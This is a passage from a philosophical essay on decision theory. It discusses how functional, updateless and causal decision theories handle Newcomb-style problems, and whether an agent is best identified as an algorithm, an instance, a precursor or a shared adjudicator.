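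This differs from the verdict on a predictor who models each person, and MacAskill considers the difference arbitrary. Suppose some physical feature S, such as a lesion, makes people likely to one-box and also directly causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S causes the money to appear only because another agent looks at S and fills the boxes of people who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend taking one box here, since someone is now making predictions, and he asks why the extra agent should matter. He adds that if S itself were gradually made more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point have to switch FDT's recommendation.

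Heighn denies that the extra agent matters, because in both versions only the participant computes what the participant will choose. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. Omnizoid replies that the agent, much like Newcomb's predictor, looks at a brain and acts on what that brain is likely to do. Omnizoid also argues that it shouldn't matter whether the agent runs the person's algorithm or relies on something that predicts its result. One of omnizoid's readers pointed out that this changes the case. If the agent sees only S, and S influences the person's way of deciding but isn't influenced by it, then S would be the same even if the person had a different way of deciding. The reader seems right about the case as MacAskill describes it, but an agent who examined the whole brain and worked out what it would do would be a predictor in the ordinary sense.

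MacAskill's gradual series is harder to answer. Heighn says that a small change can reasonably make a difference, just as it can when a predictor's accuracy falls below the level at which one-boxing pays. We can apply this to a Prometheus who is partly a modeller and partly a statistician. Let d be the chance that he judged a blueprint by working out what the person's algorithm would return. Otherwise he went by genes alone, and in that case suppose that he used half of the blueprints. If existing is worth V dollars, leaving $100 behind has the higher ex ante value when

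d × (V + $100) > (1 − d) × ½ × $100

If d is 1%, this is true when V is above $4,850. As d falls towards 0, the required V rises without limit, and when d is 0 the person should take both boxes however much they value existing. The recommendation still switches at a particular point, but the two policies are equally good there, so a tiny physical change only slightly alters how much better one policy is than the other.

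This answer works if d is the chance that Prometheus used one method rather than the other. It is less clear what d would be if he always used a single method between the two, such as a crude questionnaire about how a person with those genes would tend to reason.

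## Which algorithm the agent is and which instances run it

A questionnaire about how someone tends to reason captures only part of how that person decides. It is hard to say whether it captures the person's *algorithm*, because it is unclear whether a person has exactly one. The view that the agent is the algorithm has to settle whether a person has exactly one algorithm. The view that the agent is an instance has a similar problem, because it requires a fact about which instance the agent is.

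### What program is a person?

The economist Robin Hanson raised the first problem on LessWrong by asking readers what program they were. Under timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, agents choose as if they controlled the output of the computation they implement. Hanson objected that no physical object implements just one computation, because there are astronomically many ways to divide an object into a program and the data it works on. At one extreme, the program is the laws of physics and the data is the arrangement of the object's particles. Every object then runs the same program, so an agent that saw itself this way would choose as if it controlled every object in the universe. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data, and the agent would choose as if it controlled only its present state.

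Yudkowsky replied that the relevant computation is the formula that picks the act with the highest expected utility, not the whole brain. The agent asks what else would be true if this formula had a given result. He thought the agent could describe the formula in several ways without harm. Suppose you type 3 + 3 into a calculator and it displays 6. You can take this as a fact about addition, about circuits of that design, or about 2 × 3. Each reading may tell you something different about a second calculator, but your conclusions will be consistent if you reason soundly.

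Another participant asked whether, in a prisoner's dilemma between two players whose programs are similar but not identical, one player should regard itself as controlling both choices or only its own. Yudkowsky answered that an outsider who learned one player's output would have the same trouble inferring the other's, so the difficulty is a general one in reasoning about mathematics. That seems right, but the theory then depends on a method of reasoning that nobody has.

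He also conceded two gaps. The first is that people can at best approximate the formula, and he left open whether they should ask about the formula's result or the result of their own approximation. The second concerns the difference between observing an output and supposing one. If you saw a copy of your decision procedure choose an act, you could infer that the act had the highest expected utility. An agent that merely supposes its procedure chooses the act must not infer this, or every act would look best while the agent was considering it.

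Other readers suggested that the right division depends on the problem. On one proposal, the program is whatever the agent fully controls and can keep the same across all the situations in the problem, and everything else is data. Someone studying how a company should act in a market can treat the whole company as the program. If office politics matter, the program is only one employee, and if that employee procrastinates, it is only part of the employee's mind. Another suggestion was that an agent starts out with a division, as it starts out with prior probabilities. This may be enough for an AI whose designers have already separated its program from its data, but nobody has done this for a human being.

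CDT needs a theory of identity too. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could in principle identify with both players and choose among the four pairs of acts. CDT assumes, without explanation, that the player has only two options. But a causal decision theorist can usually rely on common sense about where one body ends, which is little help in deciding where an algorithm ends.

### A weaker predictor

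Nate Soares limits the algorithm to the part of a person that the predictor can work through. He imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, who cannot foresee what a person will draw but can easily foresee whether they will take one box. On his account, the simple procedure that Omicron has worked through, not the whole person, controls the contents of the box. People can partly control how much of themselves enters into a choice. They can reduce the problem to a short calculation, or let their mood and latest train of thought decide, as Aaronson's letter-counting chooser does.

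A reader of Soares's notes pointed out that many people have not settled on a procedure. Suppose Omicron can work out what CDT and FDT each recommend but cannot tell which one a person will adopt. The reader thought such a person has no incentive to become someone who takes one box.

Suppose Omicron tosses a fair coin for each person to decide whether to apply FDT or CDT, and fills Box B if that theory recommends one box. An agent that already follows FDT reasons that if FDT recommends one box, the box will be full half the time, for an expected $500,000. If FDT recommends both boxes, Box B will always be empty and the agent will get $1,000. So FDT recommends one box. But an undecided person who adopts CDT has the same chance of a full box, because the coin and the two recommendations are the same, and also takes the $1,000, for an expected $501,000.

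Omicron's prediction depends on what FDT recommends in the case of the FDT agent, but in the case of the undecided person it does not depend on which theory they adopt. The same body contains both a theory's calculation and the wider process of choosing a theory, and only the calculation has a counterpart in Omicron's reasoning. The relevant algorithm is therefore whichever part of the person the predictor modeled, so Soares's account gives no general answer to Hanson's question.

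If Prometheus could foresee what an adult would do after adopting either theory, but not which theory they would adopt, then someone still undecided cannot affect his verdict by adopting FDT.

### Thinking too much

An agent can also lose influence over a prediction by finding out what the prediction is. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is good at reasoning about the agent but has much less computing power, so the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in Box B. A sensible predictor will expect the agent to do this, treat the contents as fixed, and therefore take both boxes, so she leaves Box B empty. The agent runs the calculation, finds that the box is empty, and takes both boxes. It gets $1,000, but might have gotten $1,000,000 if it had less computing power.

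The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal model of this, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev, and compares it with a case in which the agent succeeds. The model uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

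| | The agent gets the million | The agent forfeits the million |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor searches | All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length |
| The agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in PA |
| What the agent can prove | The predictor expects one box if and only if the agent takes one | What the predictor has in fact predicted |
| Result | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

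In the successful case, the agent knows that the predictor's axioms are sound, but its proof search is too short to reproduce her calculation. It can prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, so it can also prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box. The predictor finds the proof that it does and fills Box B.

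In the other case, the predictor's search is limited, so the agent can retrace every step within PA. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, the agent can prove that Box B contains the million and that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If she expected it to take two, it can prove that taking both leads to $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. Either way, it takes both boxes. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so she leaves Box B empty.

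A commenter on the post noted that in the failed case, the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to nothing and cannot prove that it leads to a million.

When the problem was discussed on LessWrong, one participant argued that nothing has gone wrong, because the predictor may as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it. If her output does not depend on the agent's choice, the agent loses only because the problem is set up that way. Another replied that she is not a rock, because she predicts by reasoning about the agent and notices that it will simulate her. The second participant seems to be right, since the predictor would have predicted differently if the agent were predictably going to ignore what it learned about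 her. But the agent cannot use this fact when it reasons about its choice, because by then it has already proved what she predicts.

Someone proposed as a remedy that the agent not look, and the reply was that existing versions of UDT have no concept of "stop thinking". When UDT chooses a policy, it ignores what the agent *sees* but not what the agent works out.

### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a way to stop. The agent first briefly runs a logical inductor, the method mentioned earlier for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the better beliefs it will have after thinking longer. If the first stage is short enough, the agent does not yet know what the predictor will do, but the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose. The agent therefore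 expects to do best by choosing a policy of taking one box, and it follows that policy even after working out what is in the boxes.

Demski applies this to a case much like that of Prometheus. Someone creates an agent to plant flowers but gives it arbitrary desires. The creator examines the agent's code carefully and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it can work out whether it exists, it will choose to plant flowers. But if its early beliefs include axioms about itself or information from its senses, it can infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and the method no longer gives this result so easily.

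A person who faces Prometheus's boxes is surely in the second position. People know they exist long before they think about decision theory, and they have no earlier stage of thought to return to. They can pretend not to know, as UDT in effect requires, but then they also have to decide what else to pretend not to know.

Demski calls his method a dirty trick because he has no rule for how long the first stage should be. The agent learns the facts it was supposed to ignore if the stage is too long, and its beliefs are too poor to choose a good policy if the stage is too short. He suggests that a decision problem can be viewed from many levels of processing power, each with its own account of what depends on the agent's choice, and that no level is distinctively correct. This is the same problem as Hanson's, except that it concerns stages of thought rather than divisions between program and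 data.

Nesov warns about the opposite mistake, in which an agent sets aside too much of what it knows. A procedure that ignores nearly all its knowledge must cover an enormous number of situations. With two possible observations and two acts, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, there are only four policies to compare. With ten yes-or-no observations and still two acts, there are 1,024 possible situations and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ policies, too many for any brain or computer to compare one by one. Nesov argues that such a procedure would have a wider reach in principle but would control nothing, because its supposed instances could not carry it out. An agent that identifies with this kind of ideal algorithm is therefore identifying with one that nothing in the world runs.

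### Precursors and successors

An agent may also influence which algorithm comes after it, as when a program rewrites itself or a person resolves to follow a new decision theory. Nesov calls the earlier algorithm a precursor. He thinks identifying with an instance is even less coherent here than in cases like his five rooms, where an occupant may not exist under some choices. Here the body exists whatever the precursor chooses, but the choice may change which algorithm runs in it.

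The example also poses a difficulty for the algorithm view. If a precursor chooses between two successors, each successor runs under only one of the precursor's options. Nesov preferred the algorithm to the instance because the algorithm returns an output under every option. By that test, neither a successor nor the occupant of a room qualifies as the agent, and the agent should be the precursor.

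*Identity and quining in UDT* reaches a similar conclusion from a technical problem, which is how a UDT agent can identify the parts of the universe that depend on its choice. The agent usually does this by *quining*, a programming trick that lets a program refer to its own complete source code, and then looking for places where the universe runs that code or something logically related to it. The symbol S in Dai's programs was meant to stand for the agent's actual code, not just to label another copy. An agent that knows its own code should therefore be able to recognise a copy that goes by another name, such as the separate constant S1 in Drescher's example.

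But recognising a copy can be a disadvantage. In the *anti-Newcomb problem*, Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is, and fills Box B if that agent would take one box. To a UDT player this is the usual Newcomb problem, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both and receives $1,001,000, because the UDT agent in Omega's simulation takes one. The UDT player would rewrite itself as a different kind of agent if it could. Omicron's coin produced the same result, also because the predictor modelled a theory rather than the particular agent making the choice.

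To fix this, the post defines the agent by its origin instead of its code. The agent asks what its precursor, perhaps a human programmer, should have built. Omega was going to simulate a UDT agent whatever the programmer built, so the programmer should have built an agent that takes both boxes.

In the simplest version of this procedure, the successor considers, for each policy, what would happen if its precursor had produced an agent with that policy, and then chooses the best one. This can fail when Omega simulates an agent of this new kind. The successor may suspect that its precursor's output was also an agent of this kind, so its own choice again seems linked to Omega's simulation, and it may take one box when it should take both. To break the link, the successor can imagine that its precursor produced only a lookup table, a list of responses with no reasoning behind them. Such tables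 are far too large when there are many possible observations, so the next version replaces them with programs and adds a time limit, without which the search might never end. Another version needs less computation because it considers only the observation that the agent has actually made, but it fails in many problems where the whole policy matters. The last version fixes this by bringing back quining.

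Some readers thought the original problem was unfair. One pointed out that any algorithm does badly in a world where a proton beam destroys whatever runs it. The reply was that the beam does its damage whatever the algorithm chooses, whereas in the anti-Newcomb problem the player's payoff depends only on the player's act. Another reader asked about a version in which Omega simulates the correct decision theory, whatever that is. The reader wanted to know why an agent that follows this theory should take both boxes and get $1,000 when it could take one and get $1,000,000. The post answers that the correct theory is the one a rational precursor would build into its successor. If agents that follow that theory take both boxes, Box B will be empty whatever the precursor builds, so building something else would gain nothing. The reader objected that this only shows the theory to be consistent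 with itself, and that an agent would get more money under a theory that led it to take one box. The reader's objection is stronger than the post's answer, unless we already agree that the precursor's choice is the one to evaluate.

Wei Dai worried instead that a successor with more computing power than its precursor can work out what the precursor built. The successor then has to suppose that the precursor built something else while knowing that it did not, which is again the problem of counterpossibles. The suggested answer was for the successor to evaluate its options using only as much computing power as the precursor had, which is close to Demski's idea of choosing a policy early.

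Defining a person by origin would give a strange result in the Prometheus case, where the obvious precursor is Prometheus himself. He wants people who take one box, so a person who asks what Prometheus should have made will take one box even if they don't care about the extra existence it might bring them. They would be leaving $100 behind out of obedience to their creator, which is not a reason that defenders of FDT have given. The method works better when the precursor shares the successor's goals, as an earlier version of the same agent usually would.

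### A shared adjudicator

Nesov later proposed a way to avoid choosing among these levels. He suggests that two agents who cannot communicate can coordinate by both following a third procedure, simpler than either of them, which he calls an *adjudicator*. In the usual picture, each agent models the other instead. The agents build the adjudicator from what they know of each other. It belongs to neither of them, but each has an instance of it in their mind and allows it some influence over what they do.

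The short calculation that the two hunters share in Soares's stag hunt is a simple example of an adjudicator. On Nesov's account, this calculation coordinates the hunters and needs to contain very little information about either of them. The account also removes the need to find each agent's one true algorithm. How much information an adjudicator contains depends on what the parties have in common, so the same person may take part in different adjudicators with different people.

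The parties should agree to follow an adjudicator before they know what it will decide, and then abide by its decision. An agent facing a weaker predictor could then keep its million, provided it had committed to a procedure the predictor could also carry out and did not drop that commitment after simulating the predictor. Nesov adds that this should prevent each side from racing to commit first so that the other has to give way.

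With Prometheus, the adjudicator would have to be some reasoning about the boxes that both he and the person can go through. If it returns "both boxes", he files the blueprint away. But he also has to foresee whether the person will act on the reasoning, because someone who goes through it and takes both boxes anyway will leave with $200. So he needs to know more about the person than the adjudicator contains. The person also could not have agreed to anything, because they did not exist when he chose. The proposal works best for parties who can each decide to rely on the same idea. Adopting it also means giving up the claim that the agent *is* the algorithm, since several agents now use the coordinating procedure.

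### Which instance, and how many

If an agent has exact duplicates with exactly the same experiences, it cannot tell from those experiences which body it is, even if we define the agent as the body in front of the boxes. Soares thinks there is no further fact to find. Aaronson is more cautious. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he says that if we want to regard the decision in Newcomb's problem as free, we have to imagine two entities, the person and the predictor's simulation, which are separated in space and time but "tethered together" and have common interests. His account keeps two instances and treats the choice as something they share.

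According to one argument, a simulated person could not even wonder whether they were simulated. Their word "computer" would refer only to things in the simulated world, so "I am a computer simulation" is false whoever says it. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) concedes that the human and the simulation may be wondering about different things, but replies that if either could tell which one they were wondering about, the two would no longer be subjectively identical. The argument about words therefore gives the person in front of the boxes no way to identify their own instance.

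It can also be unclear how many instances there are. Some computers perform every operation twice, on two circuits, for reliability. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* notes that if we count duplicate simulations separately, it seems we must also count such a machine as two observers. The machine's behaviour doesn't seem to settle whether it contains one mind or two, and the question could become harder as the two circuits share more and more of their parts.

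For decisions, the count may matter less than it seems to. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a machine of this kind and takes the answer from one of its two runs at random. If the machine contains one mind, CDT favours one box by the $499,500 that we calculated earlier. If it contains two, a participant's credence in being simulated rises to ⅔, but each simulated mind now has only an even chance of determining what is in the box. The advantage of one box is then

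⅔ × ½ × $1,000,000 − ⅓ × $1,000 = $333,000

Multiplying each figure by the number of instances gives $999,000 in both cases. The extra mind raises the credence but lowers what each mind can cause, and the recommendation stays the same.

The number of instances matters more when the agent values the instances themselves. If Prometheus gave every person he made a brain with duplicate circuits, a total utilitarian would have to know whether each body contained one life worth V or two, and could not work that out from any decision theory.

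One critic of the algorithm view holds that two people can have exactly the same physical structure and still be different people. The critic also considers physical duplicates irrelevant, because the arguments that matter in decision theory usually concern copies of an algorithm that nobody physically runs. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega may only reason about what the agent would have done. Even if we agreed with Soares that two identical bodies are both "you", it would not follow that "you" are also present in Omega's reasoning.

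That is a good objection to using duplicates to prove that the agent is an algorithm, but it does not show that Omega's reasoning is independent of the agent's choice.

### Being the same and varying together

Two participants in another LessWrong discussion disagreed about how far these questions can be separated. One wanted to merge them, holding that anything that predicts you as well as a simulation would is equally an instance of you, and equally conscious, even if it works by abstract reasoning. The main reason was simplicity, since a decision theory already needs an account of what depends on the agent's choice, and the same account could also be used to work out where the agent might be. The other participant replied that a perfect predictor might work from a person's general characteristics without creating any consciousness. The prediction would then depend on the person's choice,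 even though the person could not *be* the prediction. This participant wanted a decision theory that could be combined with any theory of consciousness.

The first participant answered that leaving consciousness open in this way makes it an arbitrary property that matter might have or lack, and gives us no way to tell which things have it. That is a reasonable complaint about theories of consciousness, but it does not seem to be a good reason to think that an entry in Prometheus's files might experience looking at two boxes. FDT does not need this claim, since it requires only that the entry subjunctively depend on the person's reasoning.

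Conversely, two agents can have the same experiences and memories but choose differently. In a discussion of how humans, who cannot read their own source code, might apply UDT, someone suggested that "if I choose A" should mean "if everything with my experiences and memories chooses A". Another participant imagined having exactly the same experiences and memories as a man called Bob, but with a hidden piece of software that makes one of them defect. Neither can tell from the inside which of the two he is, but treating them as one agent when deciding would be a mistake because their choices differ.

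A person can believe that they are a particular living body, that no simulation was ever them, and that Prometheus's verdict still varied with their current reasoning. Drescher's second way of stating timeless decision theory has this form. A person can also believe that they are a pattern Prometheus has already run once, and still take both boxes, if they follow CDT and do not care what happens to the pattern's other instances. The belief about personal identity does not determine the choice in either case. The person also has to decide whether to treat Prometheus's past calculation as fixed when comparing the two acts, and a complete theory of personal identity would not settle that.
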